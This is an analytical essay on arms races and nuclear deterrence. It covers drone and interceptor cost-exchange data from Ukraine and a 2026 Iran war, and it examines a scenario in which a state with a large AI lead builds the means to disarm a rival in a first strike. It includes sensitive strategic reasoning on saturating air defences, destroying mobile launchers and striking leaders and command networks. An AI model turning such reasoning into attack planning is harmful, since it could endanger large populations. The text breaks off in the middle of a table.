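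The game gives too pessimistic a result if states play it year after year. Suppose both show restraint, and each values every year half as much as the year before. A state that cheats gains 2 points now, but if its rival then builds as well, the cheater loses 3 points a year from the next year on. Those losses are worth 3 points today, so cheating leaves the state worse off. This reasoning fails if one year of cheating is enough to win a war.

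### Fearon's model of arming

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, built a model to deal with that possibility in *Arming and Arms Races* (2011). He observes that the usual repeated games don't let states accumulate weapons or attack. In his model, two equal states decide each year whether to build one unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has built and decides whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many arms as its rival.

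The states stop building when neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. If both have *a* units, that means:

***a* + 1 < *m* × *a***

If an attacker needs twice as many arms as the defender to win, two units each are enough, because a side that adds a third still has fewer than the four it needs. The number each side needs rises quickly as attack becomes easier.

| Advantage an attacker needs | Units each side builds before stopping |
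|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 3 |
| 1.2 to 1 | 6 |
| 1.1 to 1 | 11 |

If an attacker needs no advantage, the arms race never ends. The stable level of arms also depends on how much a state can build before its rival notices and reacts. If each state could add five units instead of one before the other reacted, both would need about five times as many arms to feel safe. A state whose AI let it build much faster, or hide what it was building, could therefore raise the stable level for both sides.

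In a version where the chance of winning changes gradually with the balance of arms, the states may instead fight at once to avoid the cost of the race. Suppose peace is worth 100 points to each state, and a war leaves the winner with 150 and the loser with nothing. At even odds, war is worth an average of 75 to each. If reaching the stable level of arms costs each state 10 points, they build and stay at peace, which leaves each with 90. If it costs 30, they fight, because peace would leave each with only 70.

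Unequal states are harder to predict. Suppose an attacker needs a 1.5-to-1 advantage, and one state has five units while the other has four. The stronger state could win by adding one unit if the weaker one added none, so the weaker state wants to build. But if the weaker state is certain to build, the stronger one gains nothing by building. Each has to be unpredictable, and sometimes the weaker state guesses wrong and loses a war. Fearon finds some tendency for races between unequal states to become more dangerous as they go on.

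In the 1980s, China seems to have behaved like a state that had reached its stable level of arms and stopped building. But Fearon's model is about conquest, and in it the loser can't punish the winner. If the loser in the example could inflict 60 points of damage, war would be worth only 45, and the states would accept an arms race that used up 30 points rather than fight.

### Whether more investment favours attack

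In the models of land invasions and cyber-attacks in Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), increased investment by both sides helps the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high. An army too small to guard a whole border leaves gaps, which a larger attacker can exploit more effectively. The gaps disappear once the defender can cover the border.

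Similar reasoning applies to cyberattacks. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and the attacker and defender are equally likely to find each one. The attacker succeeds if it finds at least one flaw the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |

Defences against Poseidon and Burevestnik might follow this pattern. Half a ring of radars is of little use because a missile can fly around it, but a complete ring makes each extra missile fairly easy to stop.

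Garfinkel and Dafoe's result doesn't hold for interceptors against ballistic missiles. At the costs in the previous section, $2 billion buys an attacker 100 intercontinental missiles, or a defender enough interceptors to stop about seven. If both spend ten times as much, the attacker has 1,000 missiles and the defender stops about 71. The share that gets through stays at 93 per cent, but the number rises from 93 to 929. The result is therefore a good reason to doubt that attack always wins, but it gives little reason to expect defence to win against ballistic missiles.

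### Slow weapons, punishment and budgets

A weapon that is very hard to stop doesn't necessarily threaten the other side's ability to retaliate. Poseidon would take days to cross an ocean and Burevestnik many hours, so neither is much use for a surprise attack on hundreds of silos. If facing such a weapon lowered a rival's score in the game by 1 point instead of 5, both states would still build it, but each would end up with +1 instead of −3, and neither would have reason to fear losing its second strike.

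Alberque thinks, however, that Poseidon's targets could include American, British or French submarine bases. A Poseidon drone already waiting near a British base could destroy every missile submarine in port, though not the one on patrol. An orbital weapon is more worrying, because it could approach from a direction with little radar coverage and strike leaders or command posts. The one tested in 2021 was inaccurate, but later versions may be better.

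The game also assumes that offensive weapons bring a lot of leverage. Jervis argued that nuclear retaliation has much the same effect as strong defences, because it removes the gain from attacking. If both states had secure second strikes, extra offensive weapons might add only 1 point to a state's score and would still subtract 2 for building them, so neither state would want them. States tend to compete through offence mainly when they doubt that they could retaliate, and a rival's AI lead would create that doubt.

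Limited budgets and factory capacity also slow the process. Russia took 12 years to get the Khabarovsk to sea, and Connolly doesn't expect Russia to build many Poseidons. China's recent slowdown is weaker evidence, because nobody outside the Chinese government seems to know why it happened.

*An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) argues that no advantage lasts very long in a technological rivalry, because others copy it or find a counter. Attack is therefore less likely to defeat defence permanently, but states have to keep paying for new weapons. If AI made production ten times cheaper for everyone, an equal race in missiles and interceptors would still favour the attacker by 14 to one, and the same budgets would get ten times as many warheads past the defences.

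## Cheap drones and expensive interceptors

Nobody has ever had to shoot down a salvo of nuclear missiles, so all the cost-exchange ratios for missile defence are estimates. But defenders have fired at tens of thousands of attack drones in Ukraine, over the Red Sea and around the Persian Gulf, and enough prices and interception rates are public to work out roughly what the defence cost. Drones can also threaten nuclear forces directly, as in June 2025, when Ukraine used them to destroy nuclear-capable Russian bombers on the ground.

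### What a shot costs

The best-known attack drone is the Shahed-136, a slow, loud Iranian design that Russia also builds. It flies one way with an explosive charge. The Marine Corps Association's *Exquisite and Insufficient* puts its price at about $30,000. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, puts the drones Iran fired in 2026 at $35,000 each and an advanced Patriot interceptor at about $4 million, so the interceptor costs about 114 times as much as the drone it stops. Even the Coyote, a small interceptor that CFR calls inexpensive, costs $125,000, about 3.6 times as much as the drone.

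Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones in the 39 days of fighting that began on 28 February 2026, according to CNAS's *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). Small Wars Journal (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that American crews used 1,060 to 1,430 of their 2,330 newest Patriot interceptors in that time. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that 759 to 827 were left by late July, after more fighting. Stocks of THAAD interceptors had fallen from 452 to between 234 and 278.

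The ratio of 114 overstates the cost of stopping a typical drone. If American crews fired two Patriots at each target, 1,430 were enough for 715 targets, about one in nine of the missiles and drones Iran launched. Many of those targets must have been ballistic missiles, for which CSIS sees no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD. Most of the drones therefore faced cheaper weapons, allied weapons or no defence.

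*The American Military's Center of Gravity*, by the US government spending monitor POGO, estimates that four types of interceptor accounted for 76 per cent of the cost of American munitions in roughly the first month, but only 10.5 per cent of the rounds. It also says the United States spent $27.45 on defence for every dollar on offence, but its totals give a ratio of about 3.2 to 1. The higher figure fits a comparison of average costs per round.

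In the Red Sea, the US Navy defended ships against drones and missiles fired by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The Navy has said its ships fired about 200 SM-2 and SM-6 missiles and 160 rounds from their five-inch guns between October 2023 and January 2025. An SM-2 costs about $2.1 million. Estimates for a Houthi drone start at about $2,000, which would make the SM-2 1,050 times as expensive. If the drone costs $20,000, the SM-2 is 105 times as expensive. No Houthi weapon hit an American warship in those months, but most large shipping companies still sent their vessels around Africa.

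Ukraine faces far more drones and stops most of them with cheaper weapons. In October 2026 it stopped 4,859 of 6,473 Shahed-type drones, or 75 per cent, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). It stopped 89 per cent of the ordinary propeller drones and 66 per cent of the newer jet-powered ones. These rates imply that about 3,900 of the drones were jet-powered, as were about five in six of those that got through. The figures come from Ukraine's General Staff, which has an interest in reporting good results.

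Ukraine's main way to make air defense cheaper is the interceptor drone, a small, fast drone that rams its target or explodes beside it. Ukrainian makers have quoted prices of roughly $1,000 to $5,000. If interceptors cost $5,000 each, a defender that uses six to bring down one $30,000 Shahed breaks even, not counting the cost of radars and crews.

An interceptor can cost much more or much less than the drone it stops. Near the front, Russia uses the Molniya, whose basic version cost about $1,500 in May 2026, and the Lancet, which can cost up to $68,000. A $5,000 interceptor costs more than three basic Molniyas but about a fourteenth as much as the most expensive Lancet. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) reports that Ukraine said it stopped 7,225 of 7,947 Molniyas and Lancets in a week.

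### Counting the damage prevented

A defender deciding whether to fire should compare the price of the shot with the damage the drone would otherwise do. In the Iran war a missile destroyed an American E-3 radar aircraft worth $300 million at a base in the Gulf, according to Arab48's translation of the CNAS article. If a drone had a 10 per cent chance of destroying such an aircraft, stopping it would save $30 million on average, so a $4 million Patriot would be well worth firing.

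The table applies the same 10 per cent chance to other cases. The values of the ship ($100 million) and the electrical transformer ($3 million) are assumptions. Each defence is assumed to work, with two interceptor drones used against each Shahed.

| Defence and what it protects | Cost of defence | Price of drone | Cost-exchange ratio | Defence cost per dollar of damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
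| Gulf: Patriot, radar aircraft | $4 million | $35,000 | 114 | $0.13 |
| Gulf: Coyote, radar aircraft | $125,000 | $35,000 | 3.6 | $0.004 |
| Red Sea: SM-2, merchant ship | $2.1 million | $20,000 | 105 | $0.21 |
| Ukraine: Patriot, transformer | $4 million | $30,000 | 133 | $13 |
| Ukraine: two interceptor drones, transformer | $10,000 | $30,000 | 0.33 | $0.03 |

Four of the five shots are worth taking, including two with ratios above 100. The exception is a Patriot fired to protect a transformer, but that shot could easily be worth taking too if there are people near the target.

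The calculation also values a Patriot at its $4 million replacement cost, but the defender can't replace one at that price in the middle of a war. A Patriot fired at a drone leaves one fewer for the next ballistic missile, so the defender should compare the damage the drone would do with the damage that missile would do. Fox News cites a report by JINSA, an American think tank, that Israel chose not to intercept certain cluster munitions to save its more advanced interceptors. That was probably sensible even if each interceptor would have prevented more damage than it cost.

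### When the interceptors run out

Suppose a base has 100 interceptors, fires one at each drone, and shoots down nine in ten of the drones it fires at. If 100 drones arrive, ten get through. If 200 arrive, the base runs out of interceptors after the first 100, so 110 get through. The attacker has doubled its spending and gotten eleven times as many drones through. This effect is called saturation, and it makes an average interception rate a poor guide to the results of a larger attack.

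A defence can also be saturated while it still has ammunition, because its radars and launchers can handle only so many targets at once. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) applies equations that naval planners use for missile exchanges. In their simplest form, the number of hits is the number of weapons arriving together minus the number the defence can stop at once. If a defence can stop 30, two separate waves of 20 score no hits, but a single wave of 40 scores ten. An attacker with few drones therefore has good reason to send them together, while one with a large stock can spread them out and wait for the defender to run out of interceptors.

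The Gulf states came close to running out of interceptors. Al Majalla's *Iran and the new arithmetic of war* reports that the United Arab Emirates detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles in eight days. JINSA estimated that Bahrain may have used up to 87 per cent of its Patriot interceptors, and the Emirates and Kuwait about 75 per cent. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, reports that just before the ceasefire Iran was scoring more hits with smaller barrages because the defenders had used up so much ammunition. Damaged radars or better Iranian aim could also explain the increase in hits. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, judges that the air defence was largely successful and that the attacks did not diminish American and allied operations.

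American crews fired 27 to 37 Patriot interceptors a day, while the manufacturer could make about 600 a year, so each day of war used up roughly three weeks of production. At the same pace, the stock left in July would last three to four weeks. The manufacturer has agreed to raise its capacity to 2,000 a year over seven years. POGO puts the time from contract to complete delivery at 42 months, and more money would not shorten that by much.

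### Cheaper ways to stop a drone

Guns are the oldest defence against drones. Ukraine uses mobile groups with machine guns and shoulder-fired missiles, as well as radar-guided cannon such as the German Gepard. Jamming is even cheaper because it uses no ammunition. A drone that loses its satellite navigation may drift off course and crash in a field, and Ukraine counts it as neutralised. FPRI, an American foreign-policy institute, cautions against looking only for an interceptor as cheap as the drone. FPRI (2025) would put more effort into sharing data so that any sensor can guide any weapon. Sharing data also saves interceptors, because two batteries are less likely to fire at the same drone.

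Interceptor drones destroyed 1,100 attack drones between the start of September and early November 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Interceptor drones destroy more than 150 enemy attack UAVs since early November*. Along with guns and jamming, they helped Ukraine stop about 95 per cent of ordinary Shahed drones.

Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones. Over three months Ukraine stopped nearly 60 per cent of one model, the Geran-4, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*. Fighter aircraft made many of these interceptions, which is an expensive way to stop a drone. UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026) reports that Ukrainian crews told the BBC some Shaheds now outrun their interceptors. But Ukraine is testing faster interceptors, and some of these have already shot down dozens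 of jet drones. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reports that Ukraine stopped 77 per cent of 1,126 jet drones in the last week of November. The rate for other types was 91 per cent, though these include cheap decoys.

Lasers could have the lowest cost per shot. Britain says its DragonFire laser costs about £10 to fire. Israel's military received its first Iron Beam laser system in December 2025. Neither weapon has a long enough public combat record to establish a reliable interception rate.

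A laser doesn't run out of ammunition, but it may not have time to destroy every drone in a large attack. Suppose it can reach 8 kilometres and needs five seconds to burn through each drone. A propeller drone at 180 kilometres an hour takes 160 seconds to cover that distance, so the laser can destroy 32 before the rest arrive. Against jets at 500 kilometres an hour, it has 58 seconds, enough for 11. Cloud and smoke would reduce both numbers.

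### Why autonomy favours numbers

Burdette and colleagues conclude that AI could give quantity a significant edge over quality, because uncrewed weapons are becoming both cheaper and more capable. They illustrate this with the Lanchester square law, a model of combat from the First World War. It measures a force's strength as the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of their number. In an example that ScienceBlog describes, 300 superb fighters, each nine times as lethal as its opponent, face 950 simpler drones:

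300 fighters: 9 × 300² = 810,000

950 drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The 950 drones win. A crewed Chinese J-20 fighter would cost an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft of this kind. If the same ratio applied here, the 950 drones would cost only as much as 202 fighters. In the past, a side that made up for lower-quality aircraft with greater numbers usually had to spend more in total.

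The square law describes a battle in which everyone can shoot at everyone. It doesn't fit one-way drones attacking a base, because each interceptor stops at most one drone, so doubling the attack only doubles the number of interceptors needed. Quality can also matter more than the law suggests. In simulated battles between swarms, *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) found that defenders whose weapons had too short a range faced an attack in effect 10 to 100 times larger. Burdette and colleagues still expect the most sophisticated systems to keep important roles.

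Autonomy adds to the advantage of numbers mainly by removing the need for a radio link. According to Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, most drones in Ukraine in 2024 still had a remote pilot and so depended completely on that link. Many Ukrainian drones can now steer themselves through the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts the pilot off. Some long-range drones navigate without satellite signals by comparing camera images with stored ones.

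Suppose that jamming stops 70 per cent of piloted drones and guns stop half of the rest, so 15 in 100 get through. If jamming has no effect on an autonomous version and guns still stop half, 50 in 100 get through, so the attacker gains by switching as long as an autonomous drone costs less than 3.3 times as much as a piloted one. Russia has found a simpler way to avoid jamming over short distances by using drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, but these still need pilots.

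Flying 1,000 drones at once takes 1,000 trained people if each pilots one drone, but only 20 if each can supervise 50. For a small state, needing fewer people may matter more than the price of the drones. *Losing the War of the Future* argues that the United States will not have the lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) questions whether the American military can shift to drones and AI soon, especially where it has to put AI into physical machines.

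Cheap drones can favour the defender, as they mostly have on the ground in Ukraine, where they quickly find and strike troops who gather for an advance. Jensen (2026) argues in *The Art of Swarming* that swarms can restore the offence if armies pair them with a clear concept of operations, which implies that the defender now has the advantage on land.

### The attack on Russia's bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with small drones hidden in wooden cabins on trucks. The trucks parked near the bases, the cabin roofs opened by remote control, and the drones flew the last few kilometres. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten of them.

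At $2,000 each, which is a guess on the high side, 117 drones cost $234,000. The trucks and about 18 months of preparation cost more, but the total is still trivial compared with the value of ten bombers, which Russia can't replace because it stopped making the main types in the early 1990s. The cost-exchange ratio hardly matters in a case like this, because the drones were launched from inside Russia's air defences and didn't have to get through them.

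The attack would have failed as a counterforce strike, however. Ukraine aimed at five bases and did serious damage at two. Most of Russia's bombers survived, and the drones never threatened its silos, mobile launchers and submarines, which it depends on more than its bombers. Russia's published doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks that would undermine its ability to retaliate. Russia responded to this attack with conventional strikes, but that is weak evidence of what it would do if an attack threatened its missiles.

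A few kilograms of explosive won't open a silo or a reinforced garrison shelter, but they could disable a mobile launcher on the road. Moving targets are difficult for a ballistic missile to hit, but a drone can track the launcher and correct its aim. Suppose each drone has an 80 per cent chance of disabling a launcher, and an attacker sends four at each of 100 launchers. If the drones succeed or fail independently, they have about an 85 per cent chance of disabling every launcher. At $35,000 each, the 400 drones would cost $14 million.

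An attacker could therefore afford to destroy the launchers, but it would have to know where all 100 were and have drones waiting nearby, since a Shahed launched from 500 kilometres away takes almost three hours to arrive. Launchers are hard to eliminate even with command of the air. In the war with Iran, the United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes, and Iran was still firing when the ceasefire came. Iran's weapons were not nuclear, but a nuclear state would need far fewer surviving launchers to deter an attack.

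Sensors may be the easier target. They can't hide or move quickly, and moderate damage can disable them. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar near Armavir in May 2024, and Iranian attacks hit several American radars in 2026. A state that relies on launch on warning could lose part of its warning system to a weapon that costs less than a car, and might not know whether a nuclear attack was about to follow.

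The danger is greatest for a small force without submarines, such as Pakistan's, especially if it keeps its weapons at a few bases. Roofs, nets and guards would protect it against small drones at modest cost, and a roof, unlike an interceptor, can stop more than one drone. But these defenses would do little against the larger missiles that destroyed the E-3.

### Whether the cost disadvantage will last

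The balance between drones and defenses in Ukraine has already changed more than once. Missiles were too expensive to use against Shahed drones, so Ukraine turned to guns, jamming and interceptor drones, and Russia then added jet engines to the Shaheds. Davis calls this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

In October, 34 per cent of Russia's jet drones avoided interception, compared with 11 per cent of its propeller drones, so a jet was worth about 3.1 propeller drones to Russia. By the last week of November, when the rates were 23 and 9 per cent, it was worth about 2.5. If a jet costs more than 2.5 times as much as a propeller drone, Russia would get more drones through for the same money by buying propeller drones. A single week proves little, but speed is expensive for the attacker too, and a drone that keeps getting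 faster eventually becomes a cruise missile and costs as much as one.

The defender's disadvantage against drones looks more temporary than its disadvantage against ballistic missiles, because one slow drone can stop another, whereas an interceptor for a warhead in space has to be a rocket with a precise kill vehicle. Autonomy could set the defence back again by making jamming useless, though it would also let interceptor drones pursue targets without pilots.

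A defence that intercepts 90 per cent of drones could preserve a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, but it would be far too weak to protect a population from a nuclear attack. Suppose 20 drones attack ten bombers, two to each, and any drone that gets through destroys its target. Each bomber has a 0.9², or 81 per cent, chance of surviving, so about eight are left to retaliate. If the same 20 drones carried nuclear warheads to cities, about two would get through.

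## A state with a large lead in AI

Nuclear powers keep several safeguards so that one failure doesn't disarm them. A state that learns to track its rival's submarines, for example, still has to deal with mobile launchers, spare command links and any missiles that survive its attack. But the weapons and sensors that could defeat these safeguards all take a lot of design, software and testing. If AI made that work much cheaper for one state, several of its rival's safeguards might weaken within the same few years.

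Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, described in a blog post and a June 2026 article how a state with a large lead in AI might overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued on 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence will probably survive. They disagree with Pimpale more about how quickly AI can produce working hardware, and how long the threatened state would have to respond, than about physics.

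### From an AI lead to a first strike

Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038. He assumes that AI has kept improving at about its recent pace and does most programming and routine office work, though it need not be superintelligent. Either the United States or China is well ahead, and he is unsure which. He puts the American lead at about seven months in 2026, but thinks a longer race would favour China because of its industrial capacity. A lead could also widen, since better AI helps its owner develop the next system. Russia appears only as a possible victim, because he expects its armed forces to rely on freely available models several years behind the best.

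The leading state uses its AI to cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth. It can then afford several huge programmes at once, including satellites and underwater drones to find hidden weapons, more accurate missiles, and interceptors on the ground and in orbit. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to become able to disarm a rival.

The attack would come in peacetime, when the attacker knows where nearly all of the victim's weapons are. Missiles from submarines near the coast would arrive in under ten minutes, and attacks on leaders and command networks would delay the response further. The attacker's interceptors would then have to stop whatever the victim still managed to fire. Pimpale thinks that very accurate missiles with small warheads could keep deaths in the tens of thousands instead of the millions, which would make the attack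 easier for a government to consider.

The leading state might also win without a war by pursuing the same programmes openly, if its rival concluded that it could no longer retaliate and gave in. This doesn't require secrecy, but it gives the rival time to work on countermeasures.

It would be hard to combine a surprise attack with a large missile shield. Pimpale accepts that such a shield would be very visible, but says that missile defence is "what makes the whole scheme viable". A rival that saw the shield being built would probably disperse its launchers and send more submarines to sea, so its forces would no longer be an easy peacetime target by the time the shield worked. The United States might partly avoid this problem by expanding Golden Dome gradually, so that no single step looked like preparation for an attack.

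His lower estimate of two years for the whole plan also looks too short, because he allows three to five years to build the shield alone.

### Where a tenfold saving would come from

Pimpale bases his cost estimate partly on the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Building and launching rockets accounts for 31 to 51 per cent of their spending, and the rest goes on research and overheads. If AI made research and overheads free, the companies' costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. For a tenfold cut, building and launching would also have to become three to five times cheaper.

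Assuming that research would be free is itself optimistic. Research accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of the companies' spending, and part of that pays for propellant, test sites and hardware. If a quarter of the research budget went on these, total costs would fall by a factor of only 1.7 to 2.3.

Pimpale has two good answers. The first is that production costs include engineers' salaries and bought-in parts, whose makers have research and overheads of their own that AI could cut. The second is that military products carry extra costs for paperwork and for staff with security clearances. Suppose these extras double the price of a military rocket. If AI removed them, eliminated the cost of research and overheads, and halved production costs, the price would fall by a factor of 8 to 13. A tenfold cut is therefore possible, but only if AI achieves nearly all of these savings.

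Large savings in this industry don't always require advanced AI. Pimpale notes that SpaceX charges about $2,900 to put a kilogram into orbit on its Falcon 9, while the figure for Antares, a rocket from the company that builds the boosters for American interceptors, is about $12,900, or about 4.5 times as much. A lagging state could also imitate some of SpaceX's methods, so not every saving would add to the leader's advantage.

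Construction costs limit the savings further. Pimpale expects AI to cut the price of a ground-based interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million. But each interceptor sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, and he doubts that AI would make silos much cheaper. The price of an interceptor with its silo would therefore fall from $91 million to $24 million, a factor of 3.8. He suggests grouping interceptors in batteries to spread the construction cost.

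His estimate of $100,000 for an orbiting interceptor depends heavily on which earlier cost figure he starts from. It is roughly a tenth of what American government auditors reported for Brilliant Pebbles in 1988, adjusted for inflation. CBO's 2026 estimate was $22 million each, and a tenfold cut would bring that to $2.2 million. The 100,000 interceptors in his plan would then cost $220 billion to build instead of $10 billion, before launch costs.

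### Reversing the cost-exchange ratio

Pimpale argues that AI could reverse the cost-exchange ratio between missiles and interceptors, because the leading state's costs would fall while its rival's stayed the same. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the price of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000. That is a hundredfold fall, but he predicts only a tenfold fall for military hardware in general, which would leave the interceptor costing as much as the missile.

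The table extends his example. The last column assumes that the lagging state's own, weaker AI halves the cost of its missiles. Both columns assume that one interceptor is enough to stop one missile, which is far from true in orbit.

| Fall in the price of an interceptor | Ratio if missiles cost $1 million | Ratio if missiles cost $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 |
| 3 times | 3.3 | 6.7 |
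| 10 times | 1 | 2 |
| 100 times | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The trend could matter even if the ratio never falls below 1. Pimpale points out that earlier arms races became painful for both sides at about the same rate, which eventually gave both a reason to negotiate. If AI keeps reducing the leader's costs faster than its rival's, the leader can race more cheaply every year and has less reason to stop.

### How much faster the work could go

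AI can't speed up every part of a weapons programme. Pimpale concedes that even infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. He calls this an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that the part of a job you can't accelerate limits how fast the whole can go. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, then:

**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)**

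If AI makes 80 per cent of the work in a ten-year programme ten times faster, that work takes 0.8 years instead of eight. The other two years of work are unchanged, so the programme takes 2.8 years, making it about 3.6 times faster overall.

| Share of the work that AI can accelerate | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | If 100 times faster | If infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
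| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

At a speed-up of 3.6, two to five years of work would replace roughly 7 to 18 years at the ordinary pace. A large weapons programme could plausibly take that long, so Pimpale's timetable is reasonable if AI can accelerate 80 per cent of the work. Once AI makes that work ten times faster, the size of the share it cannot accelerate matters much more than further improvement in the AI.

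Testing could easily take up much of that remaining share. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an interceptor is 99 per cent reliable, it must pass about 300 tests without a failure, and the same goes for the software that distinguishes launchers from decoys. At one test a week, 300 tests would take almost six years. The United States ran only 20 intercept tests of its present system in about 25 years. Cheap interceptors would allow more frequent tests. Simulations might replace some tests, but a president would have to trust the simulations.

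Pimpale also worries about manufacturing. An AI system may be able to design a cheap interceptor, but building hundreds of thousands to a consistent standard takes practical knowledge that manufacturers often haven't written down.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers a more extreme case in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have advanced by about a century, while the newest American missile submarines would still have most of their working lives ahead of them. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if the work that AI can't accelerate, such as trials at sea, now takes no more than a tenth of the total time (Amdahl's law).

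### Whether the safeguards would fail together

According to Pimpale, a disarming strike becomes practical only if the attacker can delay launch on warning, neutralise nearly all the submarines and mobile launchers, and stop what is left. Suppose each of these has a 60 per cent chance of becoming practical. If they were independent, the chance of all three would be 22 per cent. But all three depend on whether AI makes hardware cheap and quick to build, and if they succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 60 per cent. Three safeguards may therefore protect a state much less than it expects.

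Missile defence could make up for failures elsewhere only if it were nearly perfect. Suppose five submarines are at sea with 50 warheads each, and the attacker has destroyed everything else. The table shows the chance that at least one warhead gets through, assuming each search and each interception succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of finding each submarine | Defence stops 90% of warheads | Defence stops 99% | Defence stops 99.9% |
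|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 34% | 5% |
| 95% | 23% | 9% | 1% |
| 99% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |

With a 95 per cent chance of finding each submarine and no defence, the risk would also be 23 per cent. A defence that stops nine warheads in ten would barely reduce this risk, because one missed submarine would still get about five warheads through. Pimpale considers it highly likely that improved interceptors could defeat 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. To have even a 50 per cent chance of stopping all 320 warheads, they would need a 99.8 per cent chance of stopping each one.

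Some governments might settle for less than perfect protection. Winter-Levy described to 80,000 Hours a long-running dispute over "damage limitation", the idea that a state should try to reduce the harm from a nuclear war even if it can't avoid it. Most academic specialists think the last tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be so devastating that destroying the rest would mean little, but American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. In the example above, a 90 per cent defence would let through five of the 50 warheads from one missed submarine. If a government values that reduction enough to take greater risks in a crisis, an AI lead becomes dangerous well before it enables the government to disarm a rival.

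Soviet missile submarines and silos may both have been vulnerable already in the 1980s. The United States could follow most of the submarines. Pimpale reports that a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The United States did not attack. It had no missile shield to stop the surviving missiles, and the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles on warning of an attack.

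### Why deterrence might hold

Winter-Levy and Lalwani emphasise that the attacker must defeat submarines, mobile launchers, silos and command networks almost simultaneously, while the defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive. Many countermeasures are simple, such as stretching nets over roads or driving launchers faster, so the defender can use them without AI as good as the attacker's. It could also change how its missiles behave in tests to mislead AI systems that learn from those tests.

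Winter-Levy and Lalwani also doubt that leaders would use an advantage they had never tested. The United States was the only nuclear power for several years after 1945 and did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders didn't want to start another war. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what a nuclear war would look like but have only a vague idea of what losing an AI race would mean. They may therefore give more weight to the danger of nuclear war.

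Leaders can also be overconfident. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) warns of the harm that could result if people trust an algorithm that identifies missile launches after training on too little data. As a technology improves, its users may come to trust it less than its performance justifies, which he calls a "trust gap". Doubt about a working system would make a leader hold back. But a leader who trusted a faulty system might attack and then suffer retaliation, so doubt protects both sides only if leaders feel it when deciding whether to attack.

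Patell and Guest (2026) report in *Demonstrating Restraint* that Coates, in a forthcoming paper, also thinks sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to give a state a decisive strategic advantage. The state would have to meet a series of demanding technical conditions to make retaliation bearable. But Coates defines such an advantage as the ability to get one's way by every means of power and to keep that position indefinitely, which is much more than disarming one rival for a few hours. Coates could therefore be right about lasting dominance even if a disarming strike were possible.

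Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are unsure whether deterrence would hold. They use OpenAI's definition of AGI, highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They argue that nuclear weapons may resist even these systems because the weapons themselves are simple and have no network connection to hack. But they think AI might be able to attack the systems that transmit launch orders.

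Goldstein and Salib are more confident that frightened governments would take dangerous precautions. A state might let more people order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless it keeps receiving a coded signal. It might also threaten to cause a nuclear winter by setting off a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile shield could stop.

Pimpale considers a related threat, in which the lagging state would detonate bombs on its own soil to spread long-lasting fallout. Most of the fallout would land near the explosion, so the lagging state would suffer far more than the leading one. He estimates that between tens of thousands and millions of people would die in the leading state. The bombs would also be kept at fixed sites, where a first strike might destroy them. The lagging state would struggle to convince anyone that it would poison its own country, but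 the leading state might be unwilling to take the risk. Countries outside the dispute would gain nothing from such weapons and might impose sanctions on the state that built them.

### How long a threatened state would have

The case for continued deterrence assumes that the threatened state has time to use its countermeasures. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say this themselves. For them, the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states can adapt. If it does, a period of vulnerability opens. Roughly:

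**period of vulnerability = time to notice + time to respond − time the leader needs**

The table uses invented figures, in years.

| What happens | Leader needs | Rival notices after | Rival needs to respond | Period of vulnerability |
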